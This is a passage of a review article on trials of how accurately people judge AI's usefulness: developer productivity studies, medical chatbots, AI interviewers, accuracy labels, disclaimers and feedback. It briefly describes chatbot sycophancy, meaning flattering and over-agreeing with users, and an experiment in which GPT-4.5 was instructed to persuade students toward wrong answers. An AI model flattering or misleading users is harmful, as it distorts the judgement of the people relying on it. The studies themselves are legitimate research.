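Researchers test whether people correctly judge how much AI helps them by asking how much it will help with a task, or how much it has just helped, and comparing the answers with a measurement. The measurement needs a comparison group, because a programmer who finishes a job in 80 minutes with a chatbot can only guess how long it would have taken without it. In most of these trials, researchers randomly choose who works with AI, or which tasks each person does with it.

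The time AI saves on a task is how long the task takes without AI minus how long it takes with AI. People can misjudge the saving by getting either time wrong, so in the better trials participants estimate both.

### Simple tasks

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. They ran three studies with 2,691 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out striking results afterwards. The chatbot was GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

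In the second study, one group predicted how long the tasks would take. Another group did the tasks, with each person randomly assigned to work alone or with the chatbot.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Time with AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

Participants predicted almost correctly how long they would take alone, but with AI they took twice as long as they expected. The measured saving was small and could have been due to chance. On the easier version of each task, AI added ten seconds. If participants did equal numbers of easier and harder tasks, AI must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones.

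Everyone in the AI group had to send the chatbot at least one message, even to add two numbers. The result therefore reflects using AI for every task, and someone who used it only for the harder ones would have saved more time. Participants spent more than half of their time with AI writing the prompt. A better model would not shorten that time, so this finding should stay accurate for longer than findings that depend on the quality of a model's answers.

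AI also had benefits that the timings don't measure. Participants rated the tasks 0.62 points lower in mental effort with AI, on a seven-point scale, though they had expected a difference of 0.90. Wrong and poor answers were also less common with AI. Yu and colleagues removed these answers before comparing times, excluding 2.3% of answers from people using AI and 4.7% from people working alone.

In the first study, one group said they would prefer to use AI for 33% of the tasks, while another group, which had a chatbot available, used it for 47%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 20% and 38%. Yu and colleagues counted a single message as use, even if the person was only curious or was checking an answer they already had, so the gap in real dependence on AI is probably smaller than the gap between these figures.

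In the third study, using AI made people's beliefs about it less accurate. Participants were assigned to do two tasks either alone or with AI, and then chose how to do two easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Working alone was about seven seconds faster, but those who had started with AI were less likely to agree that it was faster. Most participants still leaned towards the right answer, so using AI weakened a correct belief more than it created a false one.

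In the trivia experiment by Kelly and colleagues, estimates improved once participants saw their real scores, whereas Yu and colleagues used a hidden timer. People probably need to see results to learn from experience, and few time themselves at work. However, the third study lasted only one session, and some participants may have stuck with AI out of habit.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

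Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found a larger error among professionals doing their own work. METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

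The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. After the trial, they believed they had needed 80. The measured figure was 119, a slowdown of 19%. Becker and colleagues also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted 61 and 62 minutes respectively, which was even less accurate than the developers' estimates.

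With only 16 developers in the trial, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. But even at 2%, the developers had overestimated AI's help by 22 percentage points. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, both with and without AI, but misjudged mainly the difference AI would make.

The mistaken belief probably caused some of the slowdown. Developers allowed to use AI could still work by hand, so anyone who knew AI would slow them down could have avoided the delay. Instead, they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing the results, and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Some said working with AI took less effort. People may mistake easier work for faster work, which would also fit the results for simple tasks, but neither trial tested this directly.

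### How people overgeneralised the 2025 result

Becker and colleagues warned against generalising too far. They thought the slowdown occurred partly because the developers knew their code well and the projects were large and old. They said their result was consistent with large time savings on new, small projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models might soon speed up even these developers.

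Other writers dropped most of those conditions. Fortune presented the research as a challenge to the dominant view that AI makes workplaces more efficient, although the trial covered 16 people in one unusual kind of job. Even Yu and colleagues, who are careful about their own results, write that AI slowed "professional software developers", without mentioning the old, familiar projects or the early-2025 tools. A reader who applied the 19% slowdown to AI at work in general would have gone from overestimating its benefit to underestimating it.

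In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant wrote that people still citing the result three months later would be making a mistake, because newer models needed much less guidance. The participant had also kept some tasks out of the trial, including important ones that would have been daunting without AI and large, open-ended ones on which AI might have helped more.

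That kind of selection made the follow-up much less reliable. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include the possibility that AI had no effect.

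METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20.

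Holding back even one such task can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. If the developer submits only the nine, the measured saving is 5%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts the work from 38 hours to about 19, a saving of about 50%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing tasks and people. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, METR's overall estimate rose from about 6% to about 20%, which the author did not offer as a best guess.

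Posts about the follow-up exaggerated in the opposite direction, claiming that new research had shown an 18% productivity boost (Bowley 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). That figure comes from the ten returning developers, and METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any increase.

The 2025 result is out of date as an estimate of how much AI helps programmers. The models tested are now many releases old, and METR believes that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026. The result is still evidence that developers can misjudge AI's effect on their own work, because that finding doesn't depend on the tools slowing them down. But no one has shown that users of current tools make an error of the same size, or even in the same direction. That would take a new trial, and developers willing to work without AI are getting harder to find.

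### Medical advice and a misleading test score

A developer who reports a model's test score accurately can still give people the wrong idea of how much the model will help them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the UK between August and October 2024. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical problems as if they had them, then named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

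Participants were randomly assigned to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers in advance.

When Bean and colleagues gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of success. At those odds, if a third of the people using AI succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

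The loss happened in two stages. In the first, the models did worse in conversation than when they had the full description.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

This happened partly because users left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only some of them. The models also made errors. Two users described very similar symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

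In the second stage, users failed to pick out the right answer when the model gave it. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only about a third of these were relevant. The conditions in users' final answers were barely more accurate than the full set of suggestions, so users added little judgement. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points in the first stage and at least 34 in the second.

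The models were much worse at deciding what to do. Alone, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. Participants did so 43% of the time, and those with AI did not differ significantly from those without it. Even a user who told the model everything and always followed its advice would have gained only about 13 points. A headline about the models' 94.9% would have hidden both this weakness and the problems that arose with users.

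More conventional tests did not reveal the problem either. The models usually passed a set of 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions, but exam scores above 80% sometimes coincided with success rates below 20% among users. Bean and colleagues also had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not show which scenarios real people would find difficult.

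The trial by Bean and colleagues measures how far a patient or health official would overestimate a chatbot's benefit by treating the score as the benefit. It does not directly measure overestimation by the participants, who were not asked how much they expected a chatbot to help. Treating the score as the benefit may also explain why forecasters had high hopes for language models in the laboratory trial with novices.

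The trial's use of 2024 models also limits how well its results apply to medical chatbots today. A newer model that asks better questions might prevent much of the loss in the first stage, and one that gives a single clear recommendation might reduce the loss in the second. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or only widen the gap between test scores and results. Yet in July 2026, *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* still called the three models "frontier" when citing the trial as evidence that AI is not ready to work unsupervised. That conclusion may be right, but newer evidence would support it better.

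### When people expected too little

In some trials, AI helped more than people thought. The largest of these trials concerned job interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI system that speaks and listens, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

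Before seeing the results, about 60% of the company's recruiters expected the AI interviewer to conduct worse interviews, according to Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. Around half expected the same rate of job offers and a third expected a lower rate. About half thought the people hired would be less likely to stay.

Applicants the AI interviewed were in fact more likely to get an offer (9.73%, compared with 8.70% for those who met a human). They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to start and stay for at least a month. The offers alone are weak evidence of benefit, because recruiters may have judged the AI's interviews more generously. But among applicants who accepted an offer, those the AI had interviewed were 6% more likely to be in the job after a month, so the extra hires do not seem to have been worse.

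The recruiters answered in broad categories, such as better or worse, so nobody can say how much they underestimated the AI. They also had an obvious reason to hope it would fail. The AI interviews also had drawbacks. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review them as to review their own interviews. Jabarian and Henkel found that 7% of AI interviews had technical problems and that 5% of applicants ended theirs because they did not want to talk to a machine. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, notes that the trial covered only one provider, one labour market and one type of job.

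People also underestimated AI's benefit in an early programming trial. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 trial in which 95 freelance programmers were hired to write a simple web server. A randomly chosen half could use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Those who finished took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. Afterwards, the programmers estimated a productivity gain of 35%.

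The Copilot users' average guess of 35% is weak evidence that they underestimated the tool. Only 70 people finished the task and the survey, and the true time saving could plausibly be anywhere between 21% and 89%, a range that includes 35%. The control group, which had seen only a one-minute video of Copilot, also guessed 35% on average, so the users apparently learned little about how much it helped from an hour of using it.

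*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares this trial with METR's and concludes that coding tools can exceed expectations on small, well-defined tasks. Programmers in this trial believed their output per hour rose 35%, equivalent to taking 26% less time, and METR's developers expected to take 24% less. The measured results differed far more, at 56% less time in this trial and 19% more in METR's. If programmers tend to expect a saving of about a quarter whatever the job, they will underestimate AI on easy jobs and overestimate it on hard ones. Two trials with different tools and different kinds of programmer can only suggest this pattern.

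Commentators generalised from the Copilot result as freely as they later did from METR's. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, calls the 55% figure the most repeated productivity number in the literature it covers, although it comes from one short exercise. Three of the four researchers worked for the companies that sell Copilot, GitHub and its owner Microsoft.

People may also underestimate how much a chatbot eases loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports an experiment from April 2023 in which people predicted how lonely they would feel after 15 minutes with a chatbot, then talked to it. On a 100-point scale, they expected 44 and reported 34. However, people who spent the time on YouTube also felt less lonely than they had predicted, so part of the error may be a general tendency to underestimate small distractions. The researchers excluded about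 half of all participants for failing a comprehension check, which left only 54 people in the chatbot group.

A larger version of the study ran for a week in 2024 with GPT-4. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points after each conversation, and a separate group predicted a fall of 4.4. The difference was significant when the researchers pooled all seven days but not in their main analysis, so people's expectations may have been roughly accurate by then. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised those expectations.

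These trials cannot show whether people overestimate or underestimate AI's benefits more often, because researchers chose the tasks and surprising results are easier to publish and more likely to attract attention. The trials do show that the error depends heavily on the task, and that even professionals judging their own work can be wrong about whether AI helped or hindered them.

### Faster work and more valuable work

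Most of these trials measure time, but the benefit of saving time on a task depends on how valuable the task is. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about both speed and value. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median estimates for value were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive display of their data. Building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the researcher might never have built it without AI, so counting all the hours saved would exaggerate the benefit.

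A time trial can also miss benefits. If AI lets someone do valuable work they could not have done before, there is no completion time without AI to compare against. And the trial would show no benefit if someone took as long as before but produced a better result or finished less tired.

The survey had no comparison group, and METR gives reasons to doubt the answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned to correct for a common error, or may be giving an old result too much weight.

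The survey suggests that beliefs about AI's benefit have risen as the tools have improved. Respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. Programmers may therefore still be overestimating current tools, even if the tools save them a lot of time, as METR thinks likely.

Measured gains in programming are also generally less impressive than reported ones. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of studies of coding assistants, found that positive results were most common in studies that asked developers for their impressions, while neutral and negative results were more common in studies that used objective measures. This is also a reason to be cautious about the gains executives report.

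Even when a trial measures time savings well, a company that deploys the tool may not get them, because trial participants have usually agreed to use AI and many employees do not. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) describes a field experiment in which only 44% of the developers who received an AI coding tool at one company adopted it within 29 weeks. If the tool saved each adopter 20% of their time, the average saving across everyone who received it would be about 9%. A manager would then overestimate the company-wide benefit by expecting 20%, or underestimate the benefit to each user by expecting 9%.

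## Experiments on accuracy labels and stated limitations

Buyers who can't tell a good AI system from a poor one will pay only what an average system is worth. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can ruin a market. He called the result a "market for lemons", after the American slang for bad used cars. Suppose a good system costs its developer £70 to provide and is worth £100 to a buyer, while a poor one costs £10 and is worth £20. If half of all systems are poor, buyers will pay up to £60, which doesn't cover the cost of a good one. Developers of good systems then leave the market, and only poor systems remain.

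In theory, disclosure prevents buyers from over- or underestimating AI systems. Suppose three developers have systems that are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and buyers can verify any figure a developer publishes. If all three stay silent, buyers assume each system is right 70% of the time, the average of the three, so the developer of the best system gains by publishing its score. Buyers then assume the other two average 60%, so the developer of the 70% system gains by publishing too. Only the developer of the worst system stays silent, and buyers can infer that its score is low. Economists call this process "unravelling".

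Unravelling, where sellers disclose even unfavourable facts because buyers would treat silence as a bad sign, is often incomplete in practice. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Life Gives You AI* that sellers publish favourable facts, delay or bury unfavourable ones, and make products hard to compare. An AI developer can report only the benchmarks on which its model does well. Buyers who don't know which tests the developer ran can't treat a missing score as a bad sign.

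Compulsory disclosure has worked fairly well in some simpler markets. When restaurants had to display hygiene grades, their hygiene improved and customers moved to restaurants with better grades. Public report cards for hospitals and doctors also influenced patients' choices, but they gave providers a reason to avoid the sickest patients, who would lower their scores. Most of this evidence comes from products that are easier to grade than AI.

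### Labels in a simulated AI market

Erlei and colleagues tested how people use labels when choosing between AI systems. Their 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether skin lesions were cancerous, whether to approve loans and whether hotel reviews were genuine. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins (about 10p) for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones 15%.

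Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, depending on the participant's group. A new set of ten replaced the old one after every decision, so participants could learn how common poor systems were but could not find a good one and keep using it.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw a label giving each system's accuracy on a test. Every good system and a third of the poor ones scored about 90%, while the other poor ones scored about 65%. A low score therefore always meant a poor system, but a high score did not guarantee a good one, as with real benchmark scores.

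The table's two middle columns follow from the set-up, and the last column gives the measured difference in earnings between people who saw labels and people who didn't.

| Poor systems in ten | Success rate if choosing at random | Success rate if choosing a high scorer | Extra coins per ten decisions with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 (not significant) |

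Erlei and colleagues expected participants working alone to be correct about 55% of the time. Someone that accurate should always delegate when three systems are poor, delegate only with the help of labels when six are, and never delegate when nine are. Participants adjusted much less. On average across people with and without labels, they delegated 60% of decisions when three systems were poor, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were.

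The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems. The gain of 36 coins equals 1.2 more correct answers in ten, and the gain of 24 equals 0.8. Labels therefore helped people who would have overestimated a particular poor system. They did less for people who used AI too little, although they raised the share of people who delegated every decision in a task by 16 percentage points when most systems were good.

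Participants also estimated how many of the ten systems were poor. Without labels, they guessed too many when the answer was three and too few when it was six or nine. Their guesses barely improved, even though they found out after every decision whether it had been correct. The over- and underestimates could arise without any bias about AI, because anyone who is unsure and answers near the middle of a scale from 0 to 10 will overestimate three and underestimate nine.

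Erlei and colleagues conclude that people used labels less effectively as poor systems became more common. By their calculation, people with labels chose poor systems 15 percentage points too often when six were poor and 55 points too often when nine were poor. The standard behind these figures seems too strict. When nine were poor, three of the four systems with high scores were poor, so even someone who always chose a high-scoring system would get a poor one 75% of the time, and nobody could exceed that rate by 55 points. The labels probably helped less in this group mainly because they contained less information.

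Another 30 people, for whom nine in ten systems were poor, also saw a data-quality rating that let them identify the good one with certainty. They delegated only 58% of their decisions, although the good system was right 90% of the time. They earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people without any information, but 147 fewer over the whole experiment than they would have by delegating every decision.

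Participants clearly underrelied on the good system, but they may not have underestimated it. They may have believed the 90% figure and still preferred to decide for themselves, or they may have overrated their own judgement. The presence of many poor systems may also have made them wary of the good one. Erlei and colleagues did not test full information where most systems were good, and people might have trusted the good system more in that setting.

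The experiment's conditions also favored labels more than a real market would. Every label was true, and participants knew how often a poor system got a high score. The poor systems did worse than chance on two-choice questions, so avoiding them was unusually valuable.

### When a label and experience disagree

A system's accuracy on a particular user's cases can differ from the test accuracy on its label, even if the label is correct. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach studied what people believe when this happens. Participants predicted whether someone on a speed date would want to see their partner again, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

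The first experiment split 1,994 people into groups. Some heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in a large data set. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases, they learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%, and then did 20 more.

At first, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the others did. The stated accuracy accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, but only 1.4% after they had seen the scores.

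The gap between the groups closed mostly because agreement with the model rose in the groups where it had been lower. People in every group agreed with the model more often after seeing the scores, even those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then learned that it got 80%. They seem to have compared the model's score with their own rather than with the accuracy they had first read, and only 3.4% of them had done at least as well as the model. The scores therefore mainly helped people who had been relying on the model too little.

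Seeing the model perform poorly weakened the effect of a high stated accuracy but did not always remove it. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. When it got 100% right, people who had been told its accuracy was 90% still followed it more than people who had been told 60%. When it got 55% right, there was no significant difference between the two groups. But when the model scored 55% in a third experiment, with 1,042 people, those told 90% still followed it more than those told 50%.

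People may also give their own experience too much weight. A model that gets 16 of 20 cases right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 58% to 92%. A large test is a better guide than 20 observations if the user's cases resemble those in the test, but otherwise the user's own observations may be the only relevant evidence. A label would help more if it described the test cases, so that users could tell whether their own are similar.

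Stating an accuracy figure can raise trust even when the figure is bad. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) reports that, in an experiment on detecting deception, people trusted a machine's predictions more when they read that it was 50% accurate than when they read nothing about its accuracy. When the researchers also explained the figure as a frequency (how many predictions out of a given number would be right), the 50% statement had almost no effect. People who don't understand an accuracy figure may take it as a sign of quality, whatever the number is.

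Stating a system's accuracy does not always increase trust in it. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found no significant increase in trust when an accuracy statement was shown with guidelines for the task. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand a system's accuracy but did not necessarily improve how they relied on it.

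### Overselling and underselling a chatbot

Accuracy figures for a yes-or-no prediction are simpler than the information people get about chatbots, which is often a model's name and its place in a ranking. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use, a better one or a worse one.

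People who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 for people who expected a worse one. Everyone then used their model to generate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms. Afterwards, people who had seen an inflated description lowered their ratings and people who had seen an unflattering one raised theirs. The oversold group still gave higher ratings, even though its models were weaker on average, because the best model in the range could not be oversold.

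The description did not detectably affect the quality of people's work, which depended on the model they were actually using. But on the acronym task, the text oversold users submitted scored about twice as high for similarity to the model's own wording as undersold users' text (0.32 against 0.17). This may be a sign of overreliance, although the quality scores show no harm from it.

GPT-5 assigned those scores, and it agreed with human raters only weakly, about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The scores still revealed differences between the models, so they would probably also have revealed a large effect of the description.

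Morabito and colleagues also found that changes in people's opinion of a model were strongly related to whether it had met expectations and how confident people had become in working with it, but unrelated to how good their work was. A company that asks its staff to rate a new AI tool may therefore learn more about how it introduced the tool than about what the tool can do.

### Showing people a system's limits

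Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, found that describing an AI system's weaknesses raised people's expectations of it rather than lowering them. They asked 418 UK adults to assess a system that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. For each of 15 cases, participants saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the result. They then rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the prediction and how accurate they thought it was.

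Participants first got one of five introductions. The first had no examples, the second had two confident predictions, the third had two unconfident predictions, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction.

People who saw the demonstration rated their trust in the AI at 73 on average, compared with 67 among people who saw no examples. They also estimated its accuracy to be about 6 points higher. After Ventura and colleagues adjusted for background differences, such as how readily people trust AI in general, the gaps were 5.7 points for trust and 5.6 for estimated accuracy. On a longer questionnaire about trust in the whole system, the difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

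Perhaps people took the demonstration as a sign of honesty, or assumed that someone who had found these faults must have examined the system carefully. But the weaknesses may not have mattered at all. People who saw one confident and one unconfident example, without the demonstration, gave ratings in between, and these did not differ significantly from the demonstration group's. Simply seeing more information about the AI might have produced the increase.

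People who saw examples of confident predictions gave much the same ratings as people who saw unconfident ones, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no examples. This is weak evidence about examples of success and failure in general, because a prediction's confidence doesn't always match its correctness.

An increase of 6 points helps people who underestimate a system and harms people who overestimate it. On average, participants did not greatly underestimate or overestimate the AI. Trust ratings in all five groups were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's accuracy on the cases people had seen, though Ventura and colleagues warn that the match could be a coincidence. They also compared people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The demonstration group's calibration differed significantly from that of the no-example group on three of the six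 measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. No other introduction had as consistent an effect, though the demonstration's effect still depended on the measure used.

The cases people saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. Each participant got one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings were from the AI's performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in the AI's performance and that using a system influences people more than an introduction does.

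The 31% figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. When the AI's performance varies between sets, the set will account for much of the error even if people notice no difference and keep their ratings the same. It would account for none of the error if people adjusted their ratings perfectly. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction added about 5%. People probably noticed some of the difference in performance but did not adjust their ratings enough.

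Their judgements did not steadily improve over the 15 cases either. Trust fell by about 0.2 points per case, but this trend was no longer significant once the analysis included the introductions. This isn't surprising, because participants never found out whether the AI had been right. Ventura and colleagues cite *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), among other papers, as evidence that a system's observed accuracy often influences people more than its stated accuracy, but people can observe accuracy only if someone tells them the correct answers.

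Warnings in words have had small effects. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,610 people on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them too readily. Among people warned that the AI was sycophantic, trust in its performance was 0.11 standard deviations lower, enough to move someone from the middle of the unwarned group to about the 46th percentile. The warning barely changed how much the AI's advice influenced them. It could make beliefs slightly more accurate among people who overestimate the AI, but would make them slightly less accurate among people who underestimate it, and neither group would act very differently.

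### Practice with feedback

People learn much more about a system when they find out which of its answers were right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer two-choice questions on science, logic and probability. The students then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

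In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. When they disagreed with the assistant that was always right, the share who adopted its answer rose from 80% on the first question to 95% on the fourth. With the assistant that was always wrong, the share fell from 56% to 35%. Feedback therefore helped students who trusted a good assistant too little as well as those who trusted a bad one too much.

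Jones and colleagues chose a fifth question that the student had been unsure about, and 61% of students still adopted the answer of the assistant that had been wrong four times in a row. They had noticed its errors, rating how often it said wrong things at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the assistant that had always been right. Their beliefs had become more accurate, but many still accepted a persuasive argument on a question they found difficult.

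Without feedback, students did not learn which assistant to trust. Across four experiments, people who got feedback followed a consistently right assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Those who got no feedback followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. People also tended to rely on the assistants heavily at first and less after errors, so in this series feedback helped overestimators more than underestimators.

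In the speed-dating experiments, by contrast, seeing the model's score mostly made people rely on it more. Without the score, participants saw only a yes or no from a model that was better than nearly all of them, and they often ignored it. The students, however, talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Feedback can correct overestimation or underestimation, and which one it corrects more often depends on what people believed beforehand.

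Feedback also works quickly only when the differences in accuracy are large, and no real product is wrong every time. A system that is right 90% of the time has a 59% chance of answering five questions correctly in a row, so five rounds of practice will often leave people thinking it never fails. Telling 90% from 95% takes well over a hundred checked answers, and in many jobs that difference determines whether the system's work is worth checking. A stated accuracy from a large test can be precise enough to show the difference. Practice can then show users whether the test applies to their own work.

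People may not change their minds enough even when the evidence is clear. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared people's revised estimates of an AI's accuracy with those required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. For example, if the evidence justified lowering an estimate from 90% to 70%, someone moving half as far would stop at 80%. People who thought the AI was more accurate delegated more to it, so the remaining error probably affected their decisions.

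Yin and colleagues suggest asking people to try a task themselves before they use a model, so they can compare its answers with their own. This is simple when answers are easy to mark, but much harder for medical or legal advice.

### Certification by outsiders

A certificate from an independent body could reduce selective disclosure, because the developer would no longer choose which results to publish. Erlei and colleagues note that in experiments on other markets, buyers paid considerably more for verified quality and ended up with fewer low-quality products.

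The evidence on trust labels for AI is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which labels made people trust AI more, and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, in which they did not. One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point", beyond which people already trust a system enough that a label adds nothing. If that is right, labels raise trust among people who doubt a system but don't change the trust of people who overestimate it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* adds that labels may also have little effect when people trust a system very little, which would make them less useful for the strongest doubters.

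Certificates might also change what people do without changing how much they say they trust a system. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) studied automated investment advisers and the effect of formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves as specified. It suggests that verification did not change people's reported trust but may have influenced how they invested. The sycophancy warning did roughly the reverse, slightly lowering reported trust but leaving the AI's influence mostly intact. An experiment that measures only trust could therefore lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate how useful a label is.

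Whether a certificate raises trust matters more to a seller than to a regulator, who needs to know whether it improves calibration. To test that, researchers would have to certify good systems, refuse poor ones, and check whether people relied on the two differently. Even from a reliable certificate, buyers would learn only that a system had passed, so someone who thinks a system is right 99% of the time would learn nothing from a certificate that requires 90% accuracy.

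## Experiments on confidence statements and disclaimers

An accuracy label or a certificate describes a whole system, but someone reading an answer wants to know whether that answer is right. Developers can attach a confidence level to the answer ("70% confident") or include hedging words ("I'm not sure, but…"). They can also show the same notice beside every answer, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

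Confidence percentages and hedges can vary from answer to answer, so they can show users which answers to check. In the worked example where an error costs £100, a user who checks every answer from a system that is right 90% of the time pays an average of £7 a task. If the system correctly marked half its answers as 98% likely to be right and the other half as 82%, the user would check only the second half and pay an average of £5.30. If it wrongly marked every answer as 98%, the user would never check and would pay an average of £10. A standing notice can't produce this saving because it is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

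### Internal confidence and what readers believe

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after calculating a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D. Suppose these are 0.10, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.20, which add up to 0.90 because the other 0.10 is spread over other tokens. The model's internal confidence in C is then 0.45 ÷ 0.90, or 50%. For a short written answer, researchers can ask the model whether its own answer is true or false and compare the probabilities of those two words.

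Users normally see only a model's answer and explanation, which may sound as assured when the model's internal confidence is 50% as when it is 99%. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in the same answers. They asked 301 people in the United States to each judge how likely 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o were to be right.

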